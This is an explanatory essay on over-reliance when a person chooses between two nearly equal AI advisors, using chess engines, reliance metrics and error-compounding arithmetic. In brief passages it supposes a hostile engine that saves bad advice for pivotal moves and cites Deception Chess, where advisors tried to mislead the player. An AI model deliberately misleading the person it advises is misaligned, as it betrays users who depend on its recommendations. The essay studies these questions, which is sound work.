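# Why people over-rely on the less trustworthy of two AI advisors when its advice is only slightly worse

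## The question and the terms it needs

Over-reliance on AI advice means following an AI system's recommendations more often than is good for the person making the decision. The problem predates today's AI. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See) describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions a more recent case, in which lawyers submitted a court brief with six case citations that a language model had invented.

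Each of those cases involved one machine. A different problem arises when a person has two AI advisors and one is slightly worse. For example, a chess player of ordinary strength might get a recommended move from each of two engines, programs that evaluate positions and propose moves, labeled only "left" and "right". Both moves are usually good, and often they are the same. Occasionally the weaker engine proposes a move that loses the game, and the player plays it because they cannot see far enough ahead to notice. After a dozen games, the player may still prefer the weaker engine. The question is why people keep following the worse advisor in such a case, and how such a small difference in quality can decide the result.

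Few researchers have studied anything close to this question. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, mapped 84 lines of recent chess research and found collaboration between humans and AI among the less explored subjects. Outside chess, most experiments test a single advisor or advisors far apart in quality, so much of what follows about two advisors of similar quality is inferred from related cases.

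### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

An advisor is an AI system, or in some experiments a person, that recommends an action to a decision-maker, the person who chooses what to do.

Trustworthiness is how much an advisor deserves the decision-maker's reliance, and trust is the decision-maker's belief that the advisor deserves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. It also says that a trustworthy person must be competent and willing to do the thing in question. Lee and See make a similar division from an engineering perspective. They report that research on trust between people reduces its basis to ability, integrity and benevolence. For machines, they use performance, process and purpose, meaning what the automation does, how it works and why it was built.

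An advisor's competence is separate from its aims. A weak engine may have no purpose except to help, while a much stronger one may give bad advice because someone has set it to make the player lose. If both were wrong on 2% of moves, you couldn't distinguish them by their error rates. But the weak engine errs whenever it misjudges a position, whereas the hostile one can save its bad advice for a pivotal decision, one that heavily affects the final result.

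Some philosophers would deny that anyone trusts a chess engine, because they think trust requires the possibility of betrayal. A person who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed when it breaks, but the clock has not betrayed them. The simpler sense of "trust" is close to what the encyclopedia calls a risk-assessment view, on which people trust something whenever they judge the risk of relying on it to be low. Critics object that this view fails to distinguish trust from mere reliance, but the objection is weaker if reliance is defined separately.

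Reliance is acting on an advisor's recommendation, whatever one believes about it. Trust doesn't always lead to reliance. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. People can also rely on a system without trusting it, because, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, they rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. A chess player with ten seconds left, for example, may play whatever move is on the screen. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor substitute for a record of what people did.

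Lee and See say trust has good *resolution* when differences in a system's capability produce corresponding differences in trust, and poor resolution when a wide range of capability maps onto a narrow range of trust. They had single systems of varying quality in mind, but the term also bears on close advisors. If people's trust in engines has poor resolution, they will probably trust two engines that differ by one percentage point equally, or trust them differently for some other reason.

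### The chess, and the running example

Ciancarini and Pareschi note that the strongest chess engines now far exceed Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The developers of Stockfish, a leading engine, say its superiority over humans is so large that it has become almost impossible to measure, because a human would have to play long enough to get at least a few draws and wins. A human player can therefore seldom check such an engine's advice by thinking harder.

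Chess engines evaluate positions in pawns, or in centipawns, which are hundredths of a pawn. An evaluation of +1 once meant an advantage worth one pawn of material. In Stockfish, +1.0 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.0 means equal chances of winning and losing, with a draw almost certain.

The same loss in pawns can matter a great deal or hardly at all. The chess website Lichess converts an evaluation of *c* centipawns into a winning chance with a curve based on games between strong human players. The formula simplifies to

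win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 *c*)).

A move that takes the player from 0 to −300 centipawns cuts this figure from 50% to 25%, while one that takes the player from +1000 to +700 cuts it from about 98% to 93%. A blunder is a move bad enough to turn a sound position into a lost one or give up a winning position. Stockfish doesn't label moves as blunders; websites add the label based on its evaluations.

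A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, as on the rating pages of the English Chess Federation. An Elo rating is a number for playing strength from which one can compute the expected score between two players. The international chess federation does this with tables, set out in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023). An older handbook page, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, gives a formula that closely approximates them. If *D* is the rating difference, the stronger player's expected score per game is

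E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 0.64, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Leads between top engines are much smaller, because nearly all their games are drawn. Stockfish's developers regard a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing victory. The winner scores 58.5 out of 100, which is a lead of about 60 points by the formula.

In the running example, a player makes 40 moves in a game and has two advisors. An advisor's error rate is the share of its recommendations that are wrong, which in this example means blunders. Advisor A's error rate is 1% and advisor B's is 2%. Two assumptions simplify the arithmetic: the advisors err independently, and they propose the same move whenever neither errs. Real engines satisfy neither assumption. Similar engines may well err in the same positions, and two sound engines often prefer different moves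 of equal value, so many of their disagreements give no evidence of which engine is better.

| What happens on a move | Share of moves | Average number in a 40-move game |
|---|---|---|
| Neither advisor errs | 97.02% | 38.8 |
| Only B errs | 1.98% | 0.79 |
| Only A errs | 0.98% | 0.39 |
| Both err | 0.02% | 0.01 |

The player's choice of advisor matters only on moves where exactly one advisor errs, which happens about 1.2 times in an average game.

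### What counts as over-reliance

Many experimenters define over-reliance as following wrong advice, but they do not all count the same events. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found three schemes in use, two of them in ten studies each and one in the other two. Suppose a person's first answer is wrong, the AI gives wrong advice, and the final answer is wrong. This is over-reliance under the traditional scheme and detrimental reliance under the "dominance" scheme, and it is left out of the "appropriateness" scheme. If the person starts wrong, gets right advice and changes their mind, that is appropriate under the traditional scheme but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance scheme.

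*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred when a person's first decision matches the advice, because the person would have done the same thing anyway. With two engines, the equivalent case is a move that both propose. Playing it doesn't show which engine the player follows, so there is good reason to leave such moves out. They make up 97% of the game in the running example.

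Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object more fundamentally that correctness in hindsight is the wrong test, and they say it produces a contradiction. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. These people under-relied on the AI, because they would have gained by following it more. Yet when researchers apply the usual definition to the same data, they find that most of the loss came from accepting wrong advice, and so they report over-reliance.

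Guo and colleagues start instead from what the decision-maker could have known. Their decision-maker receives two recommendations and adopts one. In their setting one of these is the person's own first judgement and the other comes from an AI, but the mathematics works equally well with two engines in those places. The reliance level on B is then

γ = Pr(the player follows B, given that A and B disagree).

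Four average results matter, all measured in whatever the decision-maker cares about (in chess, the score of the game):

- *R*₀, the baseline, is the result of always following the same advisor, whichever of the two is better on average.
- *R*, the benchmark, is the best result attainable with the information available, by someone who uses that information perfectly to choose an advisor at each disagreement.
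- *R*(γ) is the best result attainable by someone who has to follow B exactly as often as the player does, but who picks the occasions perfectly.
- *V* is the result that the player in fact gets.

The player over-relies on B when γ is higher than it would be for someone who achieves *R*. The resulting loss is *R* − *V*, the best result attainable with the player's information minus the result the player gets. Because the player must choose one engine or the other, following B too often is the same as following A too rarely.

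Judging reliance by its effect on results matters most when the advisors are close in quality. Guo and colleagues give the extreme case of two useless recommenders. Every reliance level from 0% to 100% then gives the same result, so a level far from the "right" one does no harm. For any single move, A and B are fairly close to that case.

Following a bad recommendation can be the right choice. Suppose the engines disagree on move 23, and the player knows which engine is A but has no other way to judge between them. Because B errs alone about twice as often as A does, A is right in 67% of such disagreements (0.0198 divided by 0.0296). The player follows A, but the move turns out to be a blunder and loses the game. This was over-reliance on A under the hindsight definition, but correct play under the benchmark. A third of the choices made this way will be wrong, and no other way of choosing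 with the same information would do better.

Treating the engines alike can be a mistake, even though it looks fair. If the same player follows A in half of the disagreements and B in the other half, half of the choices are right, compared with two thirds if the player always follows A. Dividing the disagreements in proportion to each engine's chance of being right helps only a little, since following A two thirds of the time makes 56% of the choices right. The best reliance level on B is zero, although B is right on 98% of moves.

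This changes if the player does not know which engine is which. When the engines first disagree in the first game, the player has no reason to prefer either one, so every policy, including an equal split, gives an even chance of following the better one. A player who follows B at that point is unlucky but has made no error. Over-reliance begins once the player has seen enough to tell the engines apart and still follows B. Telling them apart can take a long time when they are nearly equal and their names are not on the screen.

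In chess, "the information they had" also needs a limit. The position contains everything required to find the best move, so a player with unlimited time to think would need no engine. A workable benchmark has to count only what the player can use, such as the engines' records so far, the evaluations on the screen and the player's own reading of the position. Guo and colleagues do something similar for a statistical reason. When every case in an experiment is unique, the data cannot show how often the AI is right on identical cases, so they group similar cases and compute a lower bound on *R* from the groups.

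### Discrimination and response bias

A player can fall short of the benchmark by following B too often or by following B in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues call the first shortfall the *reliance loss*, *R* − *R*(γ), and the second the *discrimination loss*, *R*(γ) − *V*. They divide both by *R* − *R*₀, the most that anyone could gain by choosing case by case.

They applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI. The experimenters had made the AI about as accurate as the participants, so the experiment is closer than most to a choice between two similarly accurate advisors, although one "advisor" was the participant's own judgement. People did follow the AI more often than was best, but the resulting loss was very small. Most of their total loss was discrimination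 loss, which came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how well people pick out a signal from noise, expresses the same division with two numbers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, took this view of people who have to spot faulty AI outputs, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on it to model people who take AI advice. Let *H* be the share of right advice that a person follows and *F* the share of wrong advice that they follow. With *z* as the function that turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, the standard formulas are

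d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and c = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Discrimination, d′, is the ability to tell good advice from bad. It is zero for someone who follows both equally often. Response bias, c, is a tendency to accept or refuse advice regardless of its quality. It is negative for people who tend to accept advice and positive for people who tend to refuse it.

Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. When the AI contradicted a person's first judgement, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people distinguished right advice from wrong only weakly, and overall they took too little of the AI's advice. This is evidence against any general rule that people follow AI too much. It is weaker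 evidence about a choice between two chess engines, because someone who distrusts their own chess and rejects one engine's move will usually play the other's.

For that choice, *H* becomes the share of cases in which the player follows B when the advisors disagree and B is right. *F* becomes the share in which the player follows B when they disagree and A is right. A bias towards accepting advice becomes a bias towards B, and a bias towards refusing it becomes a bias towards A.

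Suppose a player with some feeling for the game follows B in 60% of the disagreements where B is right and in 40% of those where B is wrong. Then d′ is 0.51, a little higher than in the pooled data, and c is zero. The player chooses correctly in 60% of disagreements, but would do so in 67% by ignoring the board and always following A. The player follows B in 47% of disagreements. Following B in only about 8% would give the highest accuracy possible with this d′, which is 68%.

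Berger and colleagues found that a neutral bias works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Here the player has to choose between the advisors only when they disagree, and then the odds are two to one in favour of A, even though A is right on 99% of moves and B on 98%. A player with no lean towards A would need a d′ of about 0.87 to do as well as one who always follows A, roughly double the d′ in the pooled data.

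## How small error rates decide whole games

The two advisors in the running example differ in error rate by one percentage point, and the player's choice between them matters on only about 1.2 moves per game. Even so, a player who always follows B blunders at least once in 55% of games, compared with 33% for a player who always follows A.

### The chance of at least one error

Call the error rate *e* and the number of decisions *T*. An advisor gets any one decision right with probability 1 − *e*. If its errors are independent, it gets all *T* decisions right with probability (1 − *e*)^*T*, so the chance of at least one error is

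P = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*T*.

Over 40 moves, the chance of at least one blunder is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%, for A and 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%, for B. Someone who picks between them at random on each move has an average error rate of 1.5% and blunders at least once in about 45% of games. The player described earlier, who chooses correctly in 60% of disagreements, does so in 38% of games.

| Number of decisions | Always A | Random pick | Always B |
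|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.5% | 2% |
| 10 | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| 40 | 33% | 45% | 55% |
| 69 | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| 200 | 87% | 95% | 98% |

The gap between A and B is widest, at 25 points, after about 69 decisions. It then narrows because both advisors become almost certain to err at least once.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same arithmetic to ask how long a task a language model can complete. If a system gets each step right with probability *p*, the length at which its chance of a faultless run falls to *s* is

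H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

For an even chance of a faultless run, H is about 69 moves for A and 34 for B, so halving a small error rate doubles the length of task that can be completed with the same chance of success. Sinha and colleagues concluded optimistically that progress that looks negligible on single steps can be large on long tasks. For someone choosing an advisor, the same formula means that a barely visible drop in quality can halve the number of moves they make before an error.

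The calculation assumes that every move has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that any blunder loses the game. None of these assumptions holds exactly in chess.

### Errors that cluster

People blunder far more in some chess positions than in others. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) measured this with tablebases, which completely solve all positions with only a few pieces left and so show with certainty whether a move gives away a win or a draw. The data held 24.6 million such positions from amateur online games and 880,000 from top-level tournaments. A position's difficulty predicted blunders better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. The study covered people choosing their own moves, but engines' error rates probably vary by position too.

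The formula overstates how many games contain a blunder when errors cluster. Suppose that neither advisor errs in half of all games, and both err at twice their usual rate in the other half. The average error rates are still 1% and 2%, but now A blunders in 28% of games and B in 40%, so the gap is little more than half what the formula gives. Something similar happens if one blunder makes the next more likely, because the same number of blunders then falls in fewer games, and once the first has lost a game, the others don't change the result.

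Research on AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, has also moved away from a constant error rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew that hypothesis after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change as the task goes on. If *h* is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, its success rate at length *t* is

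S(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*h*)^*k*).

A value of *k* = 1 gives a constant failure rate, and a lower value gives a falling one. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6. On a task of length 2*h*, a constant failure rate would give 25% success, while *k* = 0.6 would give 35%. On a task a tenth as long as *h*, they would give 93% and 84% respectively. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling failure rate, because long runs tend to be on the easy tasks. If chess advisors behave the same way, the gap between A and B still grows with the length of the game, but more slowly than in the table.

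### A few moves matter most

Averages make A and B look almost identical. Suppose each blunder loses 300 centipawns and every other move loses nothing. A then loses 3 centipawns per move on average and B loses 6. This 3-centipawn difference is smaller than the usual gap between the best move and the second-best, which is around 10 centipawns (Barthelemy, 2023, *Statistical analysis of chess games*).

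Barthelemy had Stockfish find the two best moves in each position and measured the difference Δ between their evaluations. Games alternated between quiet stretches, where Δ was small and either move would do, and volatile ones, where Δ was large and the choice could largely determine the result. With routine exchanges of pieces left out, the frequency of gaps followed a power law,

P(Δ) ~ Δ^(−1.8).

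Large gaps are much more common under this law than under a bell curve. If the law held exactly between 10 and 1,000 centipawns, the 14% of positions with gaps above 100 would account for about 61% of the total gap.

One of Barthelemy's examples comes from the 2023 world championship match between Ding Liren and Ian Nepomniachtchi. At the 25th half-move of the second game, the best move had an evaluation of +19 centipawns and the second-best −58. Ding played neither, choosing a move evaluated at −65. By the Lichess formula, this cut the winning chance from about 52% to 44%, so a mistake at a tipping point need not lose the game at once. A large gap between the best and second-best moves also doesn't necessarily make a position difficult. If an opponent has just captured a piece, recapturing it may be far better than anything else, but almost everyone sees that move. A weaker advisor does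 most of its damage at pivotal decisions, where the gap Δ is large and the right move is hard to find.

There are several ways to find such positions. *Fragility of Chess positions* (2024) scores a position by how central the attacked pieces are in a graph of the connections between pieces, and reports that the score can identify turning points. Anderson and colleagues counted the moves in each position that would be blunders. Positions with only one correct move and positions with only one blunder were both common in their data.

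*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) describes the experiment closest to the running example. Shoresh and Loewenstein teamed Maia, an engine that learned to imitate human players, with a version of Leela that was nearly equal in strength but had learned only by playing itself. The team played 1,000 games against Stockfish. It played the engines' move when they agreed, and another program, the manager, chose between their recommendations when they didn't.

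Alone, Maia scored an average of 0.3995 points per game and Leela 0.3515. Choosing between their moves at random gave a score in between, as expected from the formula. Using a stronger engine as manager raised the score to between 0.478 and 0.501, and a manager trained on the results of games reached 0.544. The best manager was an "oracle" that played out both recommendations against a simulation of the actual opponent before choosing. It scored 0.799, twice as much as Maia alone, using only moves recommended by one of the two engines.

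The oracle had access to the opponent's future replies, so no real player could match it. But its score shows how much can depend on choosing between two engines whose average results differ by less than 0.05. The oracle chose the weaker engine sparingly, and Shoresh and Loewenstein infer that there is "a small kernel of high-impact decisions" that the other managers had trouble finding. It is therefore sometimes right to follow the weaker advisor on an important move, but only a player who can recognize those moves benefits.

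The value of a move also depends on who plays the moves after it. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that making the managing engine stronger helped little because it judged each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) builds this problem into a form of team chess where a coin toss before each move decides whether a weaker or a stronger engine plays it. A brilliant move by the stronger engine is of little use if the weaker one has to follow it up and cannot.

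### What one well-chosen move is worth

*How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026), a study of cheating in chess, measured how much a few moves can change the result of a game. Stockfish played both sides at an Elo setting of 1500, roughly the level of a player who is past the beginner stage. A helper, Stockfish at its maximum setting of 3190, could replace a limited number of White's moves. Each score below is White's average over a million games, with a standard error under 0.001.

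| Helper moves allowed | Random moments | Threshold method | Look-ahead method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – |
| 5 | 0.585 | – | – |

The threshold method compared White's expected score after the helper's moves with the expected score after moves typical of White's own level. It intervened if the difference reached a threshold, which was 0.205 for a single intervention. The look-ahead method estimated how intervening would affect the final result and intervened only if waiting was unlikely to gain more.

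When a player far stronger than any human made one of White's moves at a random moment, White's score did not improve. Five such moves raised the score by 0.07. One move at a well-chosen moment raised it by 0.14 to 0.19, depending on the method. By the Elo formula, a score of 0.705 corresponds to a lead of about 150 rating points, although White and the opponent were equally strong on every other move.

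The effect would probably be smaller between people. Keren compared the engines with human players rated 1500 to 1520 on Lichess and found that the humans were worse at turning an advantage into a win. When White had an expected score of 0.75 at move 30, the engines averaged 0.81 and the humans 0.64. The average shortfall was about 0.08, so Keren cautiously estimates that one well-chosen move would give a score of 0.63 between people.

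Keren added good moves to weak play, so any conclusion about advisor B, which adds bad moves to good play, is an inference. Part of that inference follows directly from the design, because the score White gained by playing the helper's move is also the score White lost by keeping to the weaker move. Following a 1500-level advisor instead of a 3190-level one at a well-chosen moment therefore lowers White's score by 0.14 to 0.19 points. The experiment does not show how large the loss would be for two strong advisors that differ slightly, or in a game in which all the other moves are good.

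The helper also chose when to act, whereas an honest but weaker advisor errs whenever it misjudges a position. A hostile advisor is more like the helper because it can wait for the right moment. In Deception Chess, an experiment in which some advisors tried to mislead the player, a single losing move was enough to decide the second game.

### When one error leads to more

In many tasks an error also makes later errors more likely. Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010) showed that when a program learns a task by copying an expert's recorded decisions, the total loss from errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

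Suppose the program errs with probability ε in the situations that the expert usually meets. The expert rarely makes mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover from one. When the program errs, it may enter a situation unlike anything in its training and go on erring until the task ends. A first error at step *t* can therefore spoil that step and all the later ones, *T* − *t* + 1 in total. The chance that the first error comes at any particular step is at most ε, so the expected number of bad steps is at most

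ε [*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1] = ε*T*(*T* + 1)/2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) state in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the extra cost is at most *T*²ε when each step costs between 0 and 1. They also note that this bound is tight, meaning the extra cost does grow this fast in some problems.

In the worst case, each advisor in the running example would give only bad advice after its first error. Over 40 moves, A would then make about 7 bad recommendations and B about 13, compared with 0.4 and 0.8 if errors had no effect on later advice. Over 80 moves, A's total would rise to 25.

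The cost grows much more slowly when mistakes are repairable. Let *u* be the most that a single mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the program itself reaches. If the expert can return to normal within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to *T*. In their training method, DAgger, the program acts, the expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached, and these answers are added to the training data, so the program learns how to continue after its own mistakes.

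*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth in every problem, even if it can query the expert during training. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) describes control problems in which errors grow exponentially with the length of the task, even though the controlled system is stable.

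These theorems only partly apply to chess. An engine analyzes each position afresh, so one bad recommendation doesn't make its next one worse. A player can also lose a game only once, which limits the total loss to one point. The player may be more vulnerable than the engine, because bad advice can lead to unfamiliar positions where the next recommendation is harder to judge, but this is a conjecture that the theorems don't cover.

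A language model's own mistakes can affect it more directly, because its earlier outputs become part of the text it works from. Sinha and colleagues tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, yet its chance of a faultless run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99%, this would have taken 69 turns. They then altered the record of earlier answers to vary the share of errors. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned at length before answering did not show this effect, so it may matter less for newer systems.

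Results from more realistic tasks are mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models and found that average success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones. If a long task is equivalent to four short ones in a row, independent errors would give about 34%, so on average the models did better than the formula predicts. Qwen3 30B did worse, with 22.2% instead of the expected 33.0%. The paper's explanation is that agents persist in an error once they have made it. But the longer tasks also seem to have been harder from the start, since GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones.

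*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It reports that agents' runs tend to go either well or badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

### When errors do not compound

The simple formula assumes that every blunder loses the game. If a blunder loses the game only with probability *d*, the chance of losing because of a blunder is 1 − (1 − *de*)^*T*. The size of *d* depends mostly on whether someone can repair the damage.

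*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a task is sound, damaged or lost. At each step, a sound task has a 3% chance of becoming damaged, and a damaged task has a 5% chance of being lost. If no repair is possible, about 10% of tasks survive 100 steps. If a damaged task also has a 25% chance of repair at each step, about 60% survive. Repair is then five times as likely as loss, so one error in six is fatal. With *d* = 1/6 in the running example, the player loses to a blunder in 6.5% of games with A and 12.5% with B. B still causes about twice as many of these losses, but the gap has shrunk from 22 percentage points to 6.

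Repair depends on someone noticing the error. Wang and colleagues used a language model to analyze 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. In 72% of them, evidence against the original error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contained only failures, so it doesn't show how often agents recover. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a success on a task divided into the smallest possible steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this result to detecting errors locally and having models vote. Without correction, even an error rate of one in a million would give only a 37% chance of a faultless run over a million steps.

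When a chess player recovers from a blunder, it is often because the opponent blunders later. Suppose each blunder gives the other side a winning position, whatever the position was before, so that the last blunder decides the result. Against an opponent who never blunders, the player loses 33% of games with A and 55% with B. These figures fall to 27% and 47% if the opponent blunders on 1% of moves, and to 8% and 15% if the opponent blunders on 10%. The difference between the advisors therefore matters most against strong opponents, who rarely blunder.

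Errors don't compound when results simply add up. If a student uses A to answer 40 separate exam questions of equal value, the expected score is 99%, and with B it is 98%. One wrong answer doesn't affect the others, so the difference stays at one percentage point however long the exam is. Results also add up across separate games. Over a dozen games, the player can expect a blunder in about 4 if they follow A and in nearly 7 if they follow B, although a dozen games are too few to show reliably which advisor is worse.

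## Why two nearly equal advisors are hard to tell apart

In the running example, a dozen games contain only about 14 moves on which exactly one advisor errs. All the evidence about which advisor is better comes from those moves. When A and B propose the same move, the result is equally likely whichever engine is better, so the player can't learn which is better from moves they both recommend, however many there are.

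### What one disagreement is worth

Suppose the player knows that the engines err on 1% and 2% of moves, but not which of them is on the left. The odds start at 1 to 1. If the engines disagree because the right-hand one has erred, the odds that the left-hand one is A rise by a factor of

(0.02 × 0.99) / (0.01 × 0.98) ≈ 2.02.

An error by the left-hand engine lowers the odds by the same factor, so the odds depend only on how many more disagreements one engine has been right in than the other. When that lead is five, the odds that the leading engine is A are about 34 to 1, a probability of 97%. Reaching a lead of five takes 14 disagreements on average, or about 12 games.

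A dozen games are enough only if the player knows both error rates in advance and finds out after every disagreement which engine was right. The engines must also disagree only when one of them errs, and real programs disagree much more often than that. *The "Dreihirn"* (Althöfer, 1985) describes an experiment in which two chess computers, Mephisto II and Mephisto III, each proposed a move and Althöfer chose between them. In the one game printed in full, the computers proposed different moves on 21 of 33 turns.

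One of those 21 disagreements decided the game. On move 28, Mephisto II proposed a knight move and Mephisto III a queen move. Althöfer chose the knight move, overlooking that it allowed the opponent a winning queen sacrifice, and later judged that the queen move would have left the position unclear. Three moves earlier, neither computer had proposed an available immediate win. A player in this situation sees the computers disagree on most turns but isn't told which disagreement matters.

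### How many games it takes

A player who doesn't know the error rates has to ask whether the engines differ at all. Statisticians usually plan such a comparison to have a 5% risk of finding a difference between equal engines and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If *a* and *b* are the two error rates, the number of moves needed from each engine is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²,

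where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to those two standards. For error rates of 1% and 2%, this gives about 2,300 moves per engine, or 58 games with each. The player must see every error, perhaps by checking the games afterwards with a much stronger engine. If the player sees only results, and any blunder loses the game, the same formula with losing rates of 33% and 55% gives 74 games with each.

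| B's error rate (A's is 1%) | Moves per engine, every error visible | Games per engine, every error visible | Games per engine, only results visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 280 | 7 | 9 |
| 2% | 2,300 | 58 | 74 |
| 1.5% | 7,700 | 194 | 245 |
| 1.1% | 163,000 | 4,100 | 5,000 |

The number of observations needed to tell two advisors apart rises quickly as the gap between them narrows, because random variation in an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of observations. Detecting a gap half as large therefore takes roughly four times as many observations.

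The player needs fewer games if both engines are tested in the same games and the player learns which one was right at each disagreement. About 67 disagreements are then enough, which takes 57 games in total, compared with 116 when the player tests the engines separately.

The task is also harder in real games than in the table. If only one blunder in six is fatal, as in the earlier example with repair, the player loses 6.5% of games with one engine and 12.5% with the other, and needs about 360 games with each to tell them apart. Luck and the opponent's mistakes add further variation.

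Short records are often misleading. If we still assume that any blunder loses the game, then after six games with each engine, B has the better record 14% of the time and an equal record 17% of the time.

Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough also helps. For very high confidence, a test of fixed length needs about four times as many observations as one that can stop early, according to *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* (Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore, 2016). But this saving depends on knowing the size of the gap. Someone comparing two unlabeled engines usually doesn't know it, and the stopping rule the paper describes for that case needs about as many observations as a fixed-length test with a known gap.

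### Many small advantages or one large error

An informal online analysis reaches a similar conclusion from chess ratings, which run from about 800 for a novice to 3500 for the best engines. If a level is 300 points, enough for the stronger player to score about 0.85 per game, chess has about ten levels.

Suppose a game is a series of 30 contests, one for each move, and the player who does better overall wins. The stronger player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of contests, but the random variation grows only with its square root. A whole game therefore separates two players about 5.5 (√30) times as sharply as a single move does, so ten levels of skill over a game become fewer than two on a single move.

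By the Elo formula, an engine one full level above another would win the contest on a single move only 58% of the time. If the engines were 60 points apart, which was the lead in the match that Stockfish's developers regard as a convincing victory, the stronger one would win 52% of the time. A judge can detect even these small advantages only by seeing who won each contest, which a weak player often can't do.

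The same analysis describes an alternative case in which a player loses by making one serious error. The two engines are then equally good on most moves, and studying those moves would not show which engine is better. On a rare pivotal move, the difference is nearly as clear as the result of a whole game. Barthelemy's finding that a few positions have very large gaps between the best and second-best moves suggests that chess is closer to this second case. But players who can't recognize the pivotal moves still have to collect game results, as in the first case.

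Under this analysis, a player who chooses between the two engines at random should get a result midway between theirs if many small advantages decide the game, but close to the worse engine's if one error decides it. The running example supports the second prediction only weakly, since random choice leads to a blunder in 45% of games and the midpoint between A and B is 44%.

The prediction works better for engines that are far apart. If A errs on 0.1% of moves and B on 5%, A blunders in 4% of games and B in 87%. The guesser blunders in 64%, well above the midpoint of 46%. When two advisors are nearly equal, the guesser's blunder rate is about halfway between theirs.

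### A blind test, and the experiments closest to it

The analysis also proposes an experiment, which its author did not run. A player plays a series of games with the help of one engine of about their own strength, which gives a baseline rating for the player and engine together. The player repeats this with stronger engines, each less than a level above the last. Then the player receives advice from two of the engines without knowing which is which, and the experiment continues with other random pairs of engines.

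The two-engine stage has three versions. In the first, the player sees only each engine's best move and its evaluation. In the second, the player can also read the sequences of moves each engine expects. In the third, the player can use the engines in any way, including playing them against each other while the clock runs.

The author expected the player's rating with two engines to fall between the ratings with each engine alone. The worse engine should lose the player a larger share of the difference between those two ratings when the engines are close in strength, and when both are far stronger than the player, because each condition makes the engines harder to tell apart. That difference is smaller when the engines are close, so the player has less to lose overall. It is an open question how the two conditions trade off, for instance whether engines rated 1800 and 2100 are easier to distinguish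 than engines rated 2700 and 3300.

Such a test would be difficult to run well. People can recognize an engine by how long it takes or which openings it tends to play. Strong players draw more often than weaker players with the same rating difference, which hides differences in quality. Engines weakened for the test also make mistakes that no human would make.

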